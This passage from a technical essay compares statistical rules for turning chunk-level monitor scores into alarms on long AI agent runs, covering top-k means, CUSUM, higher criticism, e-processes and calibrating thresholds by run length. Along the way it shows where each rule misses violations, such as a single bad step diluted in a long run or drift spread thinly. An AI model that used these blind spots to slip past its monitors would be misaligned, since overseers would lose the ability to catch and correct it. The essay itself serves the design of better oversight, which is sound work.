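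They also found that, with n tests, the sum is essentially optimal if at least about √n of them contain a real effect, and the maximum is optimal if no more than about n^(1/4) do. For a run of 10,000 chunks, those numbers are 100 and 10. Between those numbers, a method called higher criticism, described below, does better than either rule. These results are for very large n, so the boundaries are only a rough guide for an agent run.

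*The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) reports the same pattern in simulations that used counts instead of Gaussian scores. Higher criticism had the most power when about 40 of 10,000 counts contained an effect, and the maximum had the most when about 6 did.

An agent can do damage in a single step, such as deleting a database, or gradually, by widening its task without ever taking a step that looks alarming. A developer who needs to catch both has reason to consider rules for combining chunk scores that fall between the maximum and the mean.

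### At least k flags

The simplest compromise is to raise an alarm only when at least k chunks are flagged. If false flags are independent and rare, their number in a benign run approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on its mean, np.

| Expected false flags | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 3 | 95% | 80% | 58% |

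While np is small, the false alarm rate is about (np)ᵏ/k!. Doubling the length of a run therefore doubles the rate for k = 1, quadruples it for k = 2 and multiplies it by eight for k = 3. Requiring more flags gives a much lower rate on short runs, but the rate grows faster with length, and any fixed k eventually produces too many false alarms on long runs too.

The rule also relies on false flags being spread out. If they always come in clumps of five, requiring as many as five flags doesn't lower the false alarm rate.

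If chunk scores are independent, requiring three flags instead of one allows a lower threshold for each chunk. For runs of 100 chunks, the threshold falls from 3.72 to 2.62 while the trajectory false alarm rate stays at 1%. The table shows the chance of an alarm for three kinds of violation.

| Violation in a run of 100 chunks | Maximum | At least three flags | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chunk raised by 4 | 61% | 7% | 3% |
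| 20 chunks each raised by 1.5 | 24% | 59% | 75% |
| All 100 chunks raised by 0.4 | 4% | 15% | 95% |

The three-flag rule ranks second of the three methods in every case here, and it loses most of the maximum's ability to catch a single bad chunk.

### Top-k means

A top-k mean averages the k highest scores in the run. In the coding agent's run of 120 tool outputs, a contributors' guide scored 0.93 and the rest scored below 0.3. The mean of the top five scores is then below 0.43, so the guide alone can't trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.9. Unlike a count of flags, the average lets four very high scores make up for a moderate fifth. The threshold still has to rise with length, because the five highest of 2,000 benign scores tend to be higher than the five highest of 100.

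The rule needs k pieces of evidence that are really separate. If chunks overlap, one odd passage can supply several of the top scores.

The best-documented use of top-k pooling in an AI monitor is SC-TopK, a probe introduced in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* to detect people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Earlier probes often raised false alarms when a harmless conversation contained a few worrying technical terms. SC-TopK scores each token, averages the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, and then averages the eight highest window scores. Training uses this final average. At run time the full conversation isn't available yet, so the probe keeps a moving average in which each new score has a weight of 10%.

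The baseline, SWiM, uses the same 16-token windows but puts most of its weight on the highest-scoring ones. The team measured both methods with log-space AUROC, which summarises detection at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives extra weight to the low end. On the biology tests with Llama 3.1 as the monitored model, SWiM scored 65.4% and top-8 pooling scored 78.8%. Adding a training penalty for uneven scores in benign conversations raised the top-8 score to 82.2%.

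The paper reports that SC-TopK's detection rate was 35.55% higher than the baseline's at a 1% false positive rate. This is probably a difference in percentage points, since the 16.80% gain reported alongside it is 82.15% minus 65.35%.

The gain was much smaller elsewhere. On the chemistry tests, top-8 pooling raised the Llama score from 78.9% to 81.0%, which is within the variation between training runs. The team also wrote 448 innocent prompts that mention dangerous agents, such as crossword clues and requests to fix a typo. Every probe did worse on these, and SC-TopK beat SWiM by only 1.5 to 2.7 points on the ordinary AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one. This is disappointing because top-k pooling is supposed to handle isolated alarming words.

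Overlap between the windows may be part of the reason. Each window starts one token after the previous one, so a single extreme token appears in 16 windows and can fill all eight top places by itself. Non-overlapping windows would be a stricter test of whether the evidence is widespread.

Performance improved when the team raised k from 4 to 8 but fell when they raised it to 16. They attribute the drop to dilution by weaker windows. The best k probably depends on how much of the text a typical violation fills, so a value tuned on conversations of about 3,000 tokens may not suit an agent run of 300,000.

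SC-TopK is still prone to false alarms on long benign conversations full of technical language, because many windows score highly. For example, most of the probes in the study flagged players asking for advice on a video game about spreading a disease. No rule for combining scores can distinguish a benign run from a harmful one if both contain as much apparent evidence of harm.

### High percentiles

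Another way to ignore a few extreme scores is to use a high percentile, such as the score that 95% of chunks fall below. This works like requiring a number of flags that grows with the run, about 5 for 100 chunks and 50 for 1,000. If fewer than 5% of benign chunks exceed the threshold, independent false flags become less likely to trigger an alarm as the run gets longer. But a single bad chunk has almost no effect once a run has many more than 20 chunks.

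*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a method for detecting agents that drift from the task their user authorised. A language model gives each step three ratings from 0 to 1, for how far it departs from the agent's role, its goal and the available evidence. The method combines these ratings into one distance per step and uses the 95th percentile of the distances as the run's score.

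They preferred the 95th percentile to the mean because drift often shows up in only a few critical steps, which an average could dilute. They preferred it to the maximum because the rating model sometimes gets one step badly wrong, and the maximum passes that error into the run's score. They also found that the 95th percentile behaved more consistently across rating models. With three different models, a randomly chosen drifting run scored higher than a randomly chosen benign one between 97.45% and 98.86% of the time.

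However, the runs averaged only 4.92 steps, and the 95th percentile of five numbers is nearly the same as the maximum. With the usual interpolation, it is four-fifths of the highest score plus one-fifth of the second highest. In a run of 1,000 steps, the same rule would ignore roughly the 50 highest scores, including all of the "few critical steps" that He and colleagues wanted to preserve. Their ablations also use only the 95th percentile, so they don't show how much worse the maximum or the mean would have been.

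A developer who wants the same protection on long runs could drop a fixed number of scores instead of a fixed percentage. For example, using the second-highest score tolerates one bad rating at any length. This is the same as requiring at least two flags, so the threshold would again have to rise with length.

### Rolling means and softmax pooling

If the evidence is spread over several neighbouring chunks, the monitor can average the scores over a short window and use the highest average in the run. If the four chunks in the earlier example, each raised by 2, are next to each other, a window that covers exactly those four has a signal of 4 standard deviations. A run of 100 chunks has 97 four-chunk windows, and by the union bound a threshold of 3.71 standard deviations keeps the false alarm rate at or below 1%, however much the windows overlap. The monitor then catches such a run at least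 61% of the time, compared with 16% for the any-chunk rule.

But averaging dilutes shorter violations. A single chunk raised by 4 gives a signal of 2 in each of the four windows that contain it, and the monitor catches it in at most 17% of runs at that threshold. Kramár and colleagues found the same trade-off with their long-context probes, where averaging over ten tokens reduced false alarms but caused more misses. The best window is about as long as the violation, but developers seldom know that length in advance. They can run several window lengths at once, but each one adds to the number of tests.

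Softmax pooling doesn't require choosing a window. It averages all the scores, weighting each score s in proportion to e^(s/φ), where φ is called the temperature. The result approaches the maximum score as φ approaches zero and the mean as φ grows.

The length of the text also affects where softmax pooling falls between those extremes. Suppose one token scores 25, all the others score 0, and the temperature φ is 5. The high token's weight is e⁵, or about 148 times that of any other token. In a text of 100 tokens the pooled score is 15, but in one of 10,000 tokens it is only 0.4, because the other tokens together have far more weight. In a text of n tokens, a single token dominates only if its score exceeds the others by about φ ln n. A probe with a fixed temperature can therefore act like a maximum on short texts and like a mean on long ones.

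McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared several of these rules in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which serious harm could result, such as medical emergencies. The rules included the mean, the maximum, the highest rolling mean over 40 tokens, softmax pooling with a temperature of 5, and attention pooling, which learns a separate set of weights for its average.

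The attention, softmax and mean probes worked best. The maximum and the highest rolling mean were generally worse, though they did almost as well on a set of doctor–patient dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, so rules that use only the most alarming part lose information. They think the dialogues may be an exception because a few specific words revealed whether a conversation was high-stakes.

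The SC-TopK team later tested their own probe on the same six datasets. With Llama 3.1, softmax pooling was best on three, and attention, the mean and SC-TopK were each best on one. This supports the idea that averaging suits diffuse properties. But the conversations were only about 300 tokens long, so averaging had little chance to dilute the signal. Probes that averaged over the whole prompt missed most attacks in Kramár and colleagues' million-token prompts.

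None of McKenzie and colleagues' probes was accurate enough to interrupt users on its own. The best caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested. A better way of combining token scores can't recover evidence that the scores don't contain.

### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting when a process has changed. It needs no fixed window. For each chunk, it computes the log-likelihood ratio Zᵢ, the logarithm of how much more probable the score would be after a violation has begun than before. It then updates a running total:

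S₀ = 0, Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ)

The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Benign chunks usually have a negative Z, so S keeps returning to zero, and a long benign opening doesn't dilute the scores of later chunks. As *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains, S is also the largest total over all possible starting points, so CUSUM searches every window that ends at the current chunk.

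In the Gaussian model, a monitor looking for a sustained rise of 1 would use Z = s − 0.5, where s is the chunk's score. On average, the total falls by 0.5 per benign chunk and rises by 0.5 per bad one. In a benign run, the chance that the likelihood ratio from any given starting point ever reaches e^h is at most e^(−h). With n possible starting points, the trajectory false alarm rate is at most n × e^(−h). For 100 chunks and a rate of 1%, h = 9.2 is enough.

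If sixteen neighbouring chunks are each raised by 1, their Z values add up to 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. CUSUM therefore catches them at least 38% of the time, compared with 5% for the any-chunk rule. A single chunk raised by 4 adds only 3.5 on average, far below the threshold of 9.2, so CUSUM would seldom catch it.

*SafeDream* (2026), a system for detecting multi-turn jailbreaks, cites a 1986 result by Moustakides that CUSUM minimises detection delay at a given false alarm rate. The result requires independent scores with known distributions before and after the change, and an agent's scores rarely meet either condition. If a benign agent spends 30 steps reading strange logs, its scores will show a sustained rise too. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking instead for a change in how each score depends on the scores before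 it, which allows for some of this persistence but needs a good model of benign runs.

The amount CUSUM subtracts from each score strongly affects how often it raises false alarms on long runs. *SafeDream* subtracts the average benign score. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which applies CUSUM to how unpredictable each token is, also subtracts nothing beyond the average in its main experiments. Benign scores then average zero after the subtraction, so the running total does not tend to fall. With independent noise of standard deviation 1, its highest value is typically around 12 after 100 chunks and 125 after 10,000. A threshold chosen on short texts would therefore raise false alarms on most long ones. Subtracting slightly more than the benign average, as the 0.5 above does, makes the highest value grow only with the logarithm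 of the length.

A running total with nothing subtracted would be worse still. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) argues that repeated weak signals should add up instead of averaging out, and cites security software that adds each anomaly to a risk score. This helps catch slow attacks in short conversations. But if benign chunks score 0.02 on average, 400 of them add up to 8, so every long run would eventually trigger an alarm.

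*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes an agent monitor that combines CUSUM with a maximum. It tracks three groups of features, which cover the meaning of each step's output, the model's uncertainty and details of its actions. The uncertainty group has only 4 of the 43 to 60 features, so averaging over all of them would dilute a change confined to that group. The system keeps a separate CUSUM total for each group and raises an alarm based on the highest. This adds only three tests, however long the run, and the team sets the threshold on healthy runs.

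The live monitor from He and colleagues also accumulates evidence. At each step it multiplies the old total by a decay factor before adding the new score, so old deviations count for less over time. It raises an alarm if either the current score or the total crosses its own threshold. This lets it catch both sudden and gradual departures, but either test can cause a false alarm. With its two larger rating models, it left at least 95.8% of benign runs unflagged on each of three sets of tasks. Those runs averaged about eight steps, too few to show how the total behaves over hundreds of steps.

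### Sums of p-values

Fisher's and Stouffer's methods combine many test results into one. Both first convert each chunk's score to a p-value, the share of benign chunks that score at least as high. This helps when scores from different tools are on different scales.

Stouffer's method converts each p-value to the matching Gaussian score, adds up the scores and divides by √n. In the Gaussian model this is equivalent to using the mean. Fisher's method adds up −2 ln p over all the chunks, which gives more weight to very small p-values, but still not enough to catch a single bad chunk. In a benign run of 100 chunks the Fisher total averages 200, and the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is 249. A chunk with a score of 4 has a p-value of about 3 in 100,000 and adds only 21 to the total. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, proved that Fisher's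 method fails in large samples when fewer than about √n tests contain an effect and the effects are no larger than √(2 ln n).

Both methods assume that the chunks are independent, and they are much less reliable than the maximum when the chunks are correlated. Positive correlation usually makes the maximum's false alarm rate lower than the independence formula predicts, but makes a sum's rate higher. Suppose every pair of chunks in a run has a correlation of just 0.05, perhaps because some users' work is slightly more alarming throughout. The variance of Stouffer's total is then 1 + 0.05(n − 1) instead of 1. A threshold meant to flag 1% of benign runs would flag 17% of those with 100 chunks and 37% of those with 1,000.

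Setting the threshold on complete benign runs corrects the false alarm rate, but the monitor then misses more violations, because a violation spread across a run looks much like a benign run from an unusual user.

### Higher criticism

Higher criticism tests whether a run contains more fairly high scores than chance would produce, even if none is extreme. The name comes from a story John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, but a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

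Tukey's statistic compares the observed share of significant results with the expected share, in standard deviations. Donoho and Jin extended it by trying every significance level α up to some limit and keeping the largest difference:

HC = max over α of √n × (share of p-values at or below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Suppose a run of 1,000 chunks has 60 p-values below 5%, where chance would produce 50, and 19 below 1%, instead of 10. The excess is 1.5 standard deviations at the 5% level and 2.9 at the 1% level, so HC is at least 2.9. HC can be computed without deciding in advance how many chunks to look for or how suspicious they should be.

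Donoho and Jin proved that, for independent Gaussian scores, higher criticism can detect a sparse set of weak effects almost whenever any test can, even a test that is given the exact number and strength of the effects. Its threshold also hardly depends on length, since its typical value on benign runs grows like √(2 ln ln n) for n tests, which is only 2.3 for a million tests.

In practice, the smallest p-value often dominates HC. In a benign run, the chance that it alone pushes HC above t is about 1/t², so a 1% false alarm rate needs a threshold of about 10 instead of 2.3. Donoho and Jin recommend a version that considers only significance levels above 1/n, which behaves much better in samples of moderate size. But this version loses most of its ability to detect a single extreme chunk, so a monitor using it would still need a separate check on the maximum chunk score.

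The theory may also only hold with more chunks than any agent run has. Donoho and Jin's main simulation raised 1,000 of a million scores by about 2. For a weaker effect, the expected signal they calculated was still below the typical benign value even with ten billion tests.

Dependence between chunk scores is also a problem. Arias-Castro and colleagues report that Hall and Jin extended higher criticism to correlated noise, but the extension requires the correlations to be known. A benign run in which many chunks are slightly unusual, such as a security engineer's, also produces the pattern that higher criticism is designed to detect.

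### The rules compared

The third column of the table assumes a fixed threshold and independent benign chunks, except where it mentions correlation.

| Rule | Violation it suits | False alarms as runs get longer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum (any-chunk) | One very suspicious chunk | Rise as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | One odd benign chunk is enough for an alarm |
| At least k flags | Several suspicious chunks anywhere in the run | Rise, at first in proportion to nᵏ | Misses single bad chunks; clumped false flags defeat it |
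| Top-k mean | About k suspicious chunks | Rise, usually later than for the maximum | Overlapping chunks can supply all k scores |
| 95th percentile | More than 5% of chunks suspicious | Fall if fewer than 5% of benign chunks exceed the threshold | Ignores a short violation in a long run |
| Highest rolling mean | A burst about as long as the window | Rise, with overlapping windows counting as fewer tests | Dilutes violations much shorter than the window |
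| Softmax pooling | Between one chunk and many, depending on temperature | Rise at low temperatures; can fall at high ones | Acts more like a mean as the run gets longer |
| CUSUM | A sustained rise of unknown length | Rise roughly in proportion to length, if benign scores drift downwards | A long stretch of unusual benign material looks like a violation |
| Mean | Slight suspicion throughout the run | Fall, or level off if chunks share a run-level trait | Almost blind to a single bad chunk |
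| Fisher's and Stouffer's sums | Slight suspicion throughout the run | Stay constant; rise if chunks are positively correlated | Small correlations cause many false alarms |
| Higher criticism | A small minority of moderately suspicious chunks | Rise very slowly; faster if chunks are positively correlated | Needs very many chunks and accurate p-values |

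## How should the threshold be set when runs differ in length?

The simplest way to set a threshold is to choose the highest acceptable false alarm rate for a run, α, and divide it evenly among the chunks. This is the Bonferroni correction. For a run of n chunks, the threshold is set so that each benign chunk has a false positive rate of α/n. By the union bound, the run's false alarm rate is then at most α, whether or not the monitor's errors are independent. With α = 1% and 100 chunks, the false positive rate per chunk is 0.01%.

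Šidák's correction assumes independence and solves 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = α exactly:

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n)

In the same example this gives 0.01005%, so the choice between the two corrections hardly matters.

Both are stricter than necessary when false positives come in clumps. Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured this for a monitor that checks an image generator at each of 18 steps for signs that it is reproducing a training image. Scores at neighbouring steps are strongly dependent. With a target false alarm rate of 5%, Bonferroni's correction gave only about 2%. Setting one threshold from the highest score in each run gave 4.4% with one kind of score and 5.0% with another. Bonferroni's correction and the single threshold both caught more than 99% of the copied images, but the single threshold caught them earlier.

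### When nobody knows how long the run will be

A live monitor can't divide α by the number of chunks, n, because n isn't known until the run ends. The developer could instead divide by the largest number of chunks the system allows. With a cap of 10,000 chunks and α = 1%, a run that ends after 20 chunks has a false alarm rate of at most 0.002%, so its threshold is much stricter than it needs to be.

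Another option is a spending sequence, which gives each position in the run its own share of α. A common choice gives chunk j a false positive rate of 6α/(π²j²). Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these rates never add up to more than α, however long the run is.

The drawback is that the threshold keeps rising. The table uses the Gaussian model from the previous section, with a violation that raises one chunk's score by 4 on average. The total false alarm rate is at most 1%.

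| Position of the violation | False positive rate allowed there | Threshold | Violation caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk 1 | 0.61% | 2.51 | 93% |
| Chunk 10 | 0.0061% | 3.84 | 56% |
| Chunk 100 | 0.000061% | 4.85 | 20% |
| Chunk 1,000 | 0.00000061% | 5.70 | 4% |

An equal split over 1,000 chunks would catch the violation 40% of the time at every position. Other spending sequences fall more slowly, but all must shrink towards zero because the rates can't add up to more than α, however many chunks there are. Developers can also give riskier chunks, such as shell commands, a larger share of α than file reads, as long as they choose the split before seeing the scores.

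Tiny rates are also impossible to check in practice. By the rule of three, it would take about 500 million benign chunks with no false positives to show that the monitor's rate at chunk 1,000 is as low as the table requires.

### Calibrating on whole runs

Developers can avoid estimating each chunk's tiny false alarm rate by using complete runs to set the threshold. They collect a calibration set of benign runs, record the highest chunk score in each, and choose a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. The share that exceed it estimates the false alarm rate per run. The maxima reflect any dependence between chunks, so developers don't need to model it.

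The method requires the runs to be exchangeable, which means that a new benign run is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) applies this idea to two-armed robots and notes that consecutive moments within a run can be correlated as long as the runs are exchangeable.

With m calibration runs, the usual rule takes the highest chunk score from each run and ranks these maxima from lowest to highest. The threshold is the maximum at rank (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and only runs that score above it are flagged. A new benign run then has at most an α chance of a false alarm. For α = 1%, this requires at least 99 runs, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the largest maximum. Calibrating each chunk position separately with Bonferroni's correction requires far more runs. Jing and colleagues needed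 at least 359 benign runs to do this for 18 steps at α = 5%, compared with 19 when using the maximum. For 1,000 positions at α = 1%, it would require at least 99,999 runs.

But calibrating on 99 runs guarantees a 1% false alarm rate only on average over possible calibration sets, and a particular set may give a higher rate. Let q be the score that exactly 1% of benign runs exceed. If the threshold is the largest of m maxima, it is too low only when all m runs stay below q, which has probability 0.99ᵐ, or 37% for 99 runs.

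To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 1%, the developer needs 0.99ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The developer needs at least 299 benign runs for this guarantee if the threshold is based on their ranks alone, even when it is set at the largest maximum seen.

A threshold set this way is stricter than necessary. With 299 runs, a new benign run has a 1 in 300 chance of exceeding all of them, so the false alarm rate would average 0.33%. With 3,000 runs, the developer could use the 21st-largest maximum with the same confidence, and the rate would average 0.7%. A larger calibration set lets the monitor catch more violations under the same 1% limit on false alarms.

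Using more runs also makes labelling mistakes less harmful. If one of 299 runs labelled benign contains a violation with a very high score, that score becomes the threshold. With 3,000 runs, the threshold is the 21st-largest maximum, which one such mistake would barely move.

### Evidence that accumulates

An e-process guarantees a limit on the false alarm rate however long the run is. Repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test gives no such guarantee. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran a 5% test after every new observation to detect changes in how a language model graded a product's answers. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

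Suppose a monitor marks each chunk as suspicious or normal. It marks 10% of chunks as suspicious in benign runs and 40% in runs with a violation, and the marks are independent. The e-process starts at 1. Each suspicious chunk multiplies it by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each normal chunk multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. In a benign run, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the process does not grow on average.

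By Ville's inequality, such a process has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α in a benign run. This holds because the average value of the process is still at most 1 if we stop it when it reaches 1/α. If more than a share α of benign runs reached 1/α, those runs alone would bring the average above α × 1/α = 1. For a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold is 100, and four suspicious chunks at the start of a run are enough to pass it.

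The guarantee covers only false alarms, and a long benign opening can still make a violation harder to catch. After 50 normal chunks, the process in this example has fallen to about 1.6 billionths and needs 18 suspicious chunks in a row to raise an alarm. The developer can instead start a new e-process at every chunk and take a weighted sum, with weights that sum to 1. If the process starting at chunk j gets weight 6/(π²j²) and every chunk before the violation was normal, a violation that starts at chunk 51 raises an alarm after 9 suspicious chunks in a row. One that starts at chunk 1,000 takes 13. This is much better than a single process, but it has the same penalty for late violations as the spending sequence.

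When the maximum length is known, a developer can save more of the false alarm allowance for the end of the run. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for robots and other controlled systems. Its threshold keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α for the whole episode, and at or below α × a^(−(K − t)) by step t, where K is the maximum number of steps and a is at least 1. With K = 100 and a = 1.01, the monitor can use at most 61% of the allowance in the first 50 steps. This makes it slower to detect early problems.

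### How E-valuator works

The best-known use of e-processes to monitor language-model agents comes from Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*. Their monitor predicts whether an agent will give a wrong final answer, so a false alarm is a flag on a run that would have succeeded. After each action, a separate model called a verifier scores the run so far. E-valuator then computes the density ratio

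Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ)

Here S₁ to Sₜ are the scores up to step t, p₀ is their probability density in unsuccessful runs, and p₁ is their density in successful ones. The ratio is large when the scores look more like those of an unsuccessful run than a successful one. It uses the whole sequence of scores, so they don't have to be independent. If both densities were known exactly, Mₜ would be an e-process, and a threshold of 1/α would need no further calibration.

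In practice the densities have to come from data. For each step t, the team trains a classifier on the scores up to that step to estimate the probability of success, g. Bayes' rule turns this into an estimated density ratio:

Mₜ ≈ (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

where π is the overall share of runs that succeed. Because this is only an estimate, Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the false alarm rate.

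The team therefore calibrates the threshold on a second set of runs. They record the highest Mₜ in each successful run and choose the threshold from these maxima, as in the 299-run calculation. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs, the false alarm rate is at most α. Averaged over all possible calibration sets, the rate is at most α + δ, because calibration fails with probability at most δ.

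If the number of successful runs is below ln δ / ln(1 − α), the method sets an infinite threshold, so it never raises an alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues gave nine-tenths of the total allowance to α and the rest to δ in their experiments. For a total of 1%, that split requires at least 765 successful runs, in addition to those used to train the classifiers.

E-valuator was tested on six sets of maths and question-answering tasks, with 20% of each set used for calibration. The table gives the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with the false alarm rate limited to 40%.

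| Method | Successful runs flagged | Unsuccessful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score, flagged below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated density ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Raw verifier score, threshold calibrated on whole runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Two methods stayed within the limit, and E-valuator caught more failures than the other, a calibrated threshold on the raw score. But the calibrated threshold's false alarm rate was less than a third of the limit. The verifier on this task was a language model that wrote out a probability, and such models often repeat a few round numbers. If many runs share the same lowest score, the false alarm rate may jump from 12% to above 40%, with no threshold that gives a rate in between. Part of E-valuator's advantage may therefore come from turning coarse scores into finer ones.

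The raw score did badly partly because a probability of success is a different quantity from a false alarm rate. Sadhuka and colleagues give the example of a verifier with perfectly accurate probabilities, which assigns 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. Flagging every run with a chance of 1% or less would flag about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

None of this shows how E-valuator would perform at a 1% false alarm rate on runs with thousands of chunks. In the HotpotQA test, it flagged failing runs after 3.2 steps on average. It requires a separate classifier for each step, and few calibration runs last long enough to train the classifiers for late steps. After the last step for which the calibration data contains both successful and failing runs, it reuses the final classifier.

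*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for longer runs that doesn't use separate classifiers. The monitor learns simple rules, such as "the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails", and multiplies its evidence by one fixed factor when a rule applies and another when none does. It raises an alarm only if the evidence reaches 1/α between a set earliest and latest step. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems, the monitor saved 34% of the agent's tokens by stopping runs early. But it also stopped 13.6% of the runs it should have left alone, which is far too many for a monitor that interrupts paying users.

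### A plain threshold against E-valuator

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, asked whether all this machinery is necessary. Their monitor applies one threshold to the verifier's raw score at every step. They set it in two ways. Conformal risk control picks the most lenient threshold for which

(benign calibration runs flagged + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ α

For false alarms, the first method is the same as the basic ranking rule for run maxima, and its guarantee holds on average. The second method uses an upper confidence bound, so its guarantee holds for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets.

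The team compared these thresholds with two versions of E-valuator, one with the 1/α threshold and one with a calibrated threshold. On maths problems solved by Mistral-7B, the 1/α version exceeded its false alarm limit when that limit was 5% or 10%, as would be expected if the estimated density ratio is inaccurate. The other methods stayed within their limits.

The plain threshold with a confidence bound caught about as many wrong answers as the calibrated E-valuator. E-valuator caught more on conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model. When single harmful responses were scored token by token, the plain thresholds caught nearly all of them, which was more than E-valuator caught.

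These results are hard to reconcile with the large gap on HotpotQA, since a calibrated threshold on the raw score is nearly the same method in both papers. The quality of the scores may explain the discrepancy. Schirmer and colleagues used a verifier trained to score steps of mathematical reasoning. When they replaced its scores with the answering model's own confidence in its words, the share of wrong answers caught fell from over 90% to about 50% at a 30% false alarm limit. That drop is much larger than any difference between the calibrated methods.

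The plain thresholds also raised their correct alarms earlier in the maths tests, about halfway through the answer. Each monitor's average covers only the wrong answers it caught, so a monitor that catches additional difficult cases late will look slower. Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite on maths problems, where E-valuator flagged failures after 5.5 steps and every alternative took at least 6.8.

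Conformal risk control can limit the miss rate instead of the false alarm rate, using calibration runs that contain violations. E-valuator doesn't guarantee a limit on misses once its threshold is set to limit false alarms. One threshold generally can't meet both limits, and when Schirmer and colleagues kept misses low, false alarms were correspondingly high.

### Why a threshold from short runs fails on long ones

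The false alarm guarantee of every whole-run method assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, including in length. Suppose a developer calibrates on benign runs of 20 chunks, allows a 1% false alarm rate per run, and then deploys the monitor on runs of 2,000 chunks. Each new run has as many chunks as 100 calibration runs. If chunks are independent, its false alarm rate is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

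Calibrating a single threshold on runs of mixed lengths sets the overall false alarm rate, but the rate can still vary widely between lengths. Choi, Kim and Dubrawski (2026), in *Towards Universal Representation-Based Process Control*, tested stretches of time-series data for unusual behaviour. A threshold calibrated on stretches of all lengths gave too many false alarms at some lengths and too few at others. Using a separate threshold for each length brought the rate back to its target.

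Developers face a harder choice with agents, because the threshold also determines which violations the monitor misses. Suppose 90% of benign runs have 20 chunks and 10% have 2,000, with 500 tokens in each chunk. The table again assumes independent Gaussian scores and a violation that raises the score of one randomly chosen chunk by 4 on average. Every rule flags at most about 1% of benign runs overall.

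| Rule | False alarms, short runs | False alarms, long runs | Caught, short runs | Caught, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all runs | 0.1% | 9.1% | 54% | 54% |
| Separate thresholds by length | 1% | 1% | 76% | 34% |
| Rising threshold, 6α/(π²j²) for chunk j | 1% | 1% | 59% | 7% |
| Half of α for the first 20 chunks, half for the rest | 0.5% | 1% | 70% | 29% |

A fixed budget of false alarms per million tokens is equivalent to the first row, because it allows every chunk the same false positive rate. That row's threshold produces about 0.1 false flags per million tokens. Someone who uses a million tokens can expect about the same number of false alarms in one long run as in 100 short ones. This seems fair per unit of work, but about 90% of the false alarms fall on the 10% of runs that are long, where an interruption may also waste more work.

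Separate thresholds protect people with long tasks from those interruptions. They also make the monitor better at catching violations in short runs and worse at catching them in long ones. Which rule catches more overall depends on where violations happen. If every run is equally likely to contain one, separate thresholds catch 72% and the single threshold catches 54%. If every chunk is equally likely to be a violation, most violations are in long runs, and separate thresholds catch only 37%. I don't know of any measurement showing which assumption is more accurate for agents.

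Separate thresholds are also hard to use in a live monitor, because the threshold must be set before the run's final length is known. Switching to the stricter threshold after chunk 20 would raise the false alarm rate for long runs to about 2%, because they would get the false alarm allowance of both thresholds. The method in the last row of the table avoids this by dividing α between the two stages in advance. It catches nearly as many violations as separate thresholds and needs only a cap on run length.

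Each length group also needs its own calibration runs. With five groups, a 1% limit and 95% confidence in each, calibration takes at least 1,495 benign runs, and the longest runs are usually the scarcest.

A threshold may also need to change during a run because benign scores drift. *Foresight* (2026), which detects failures in long robot tasks, sets the threshold at step t to μₜ + qσₜ, where μₜ is the average score of successful runs at that step and σₜ measures how much those scores vary. The threshold therefore rises where benign scores usually rise. To choose q, the developer finds each successful run's largest deviation above the average, in units of σₜ, and takes a high quantile of those values.

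This method is harder to apply when runs differ in length. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which also describes a robot monitor, pads shorter calibration runs to a common length by repeating their final score. This gives every run a score at each step, but a run that ended at step 50 might have scored differently at step 500 if it had continued.

### Fixing the unit and the threshold before the test

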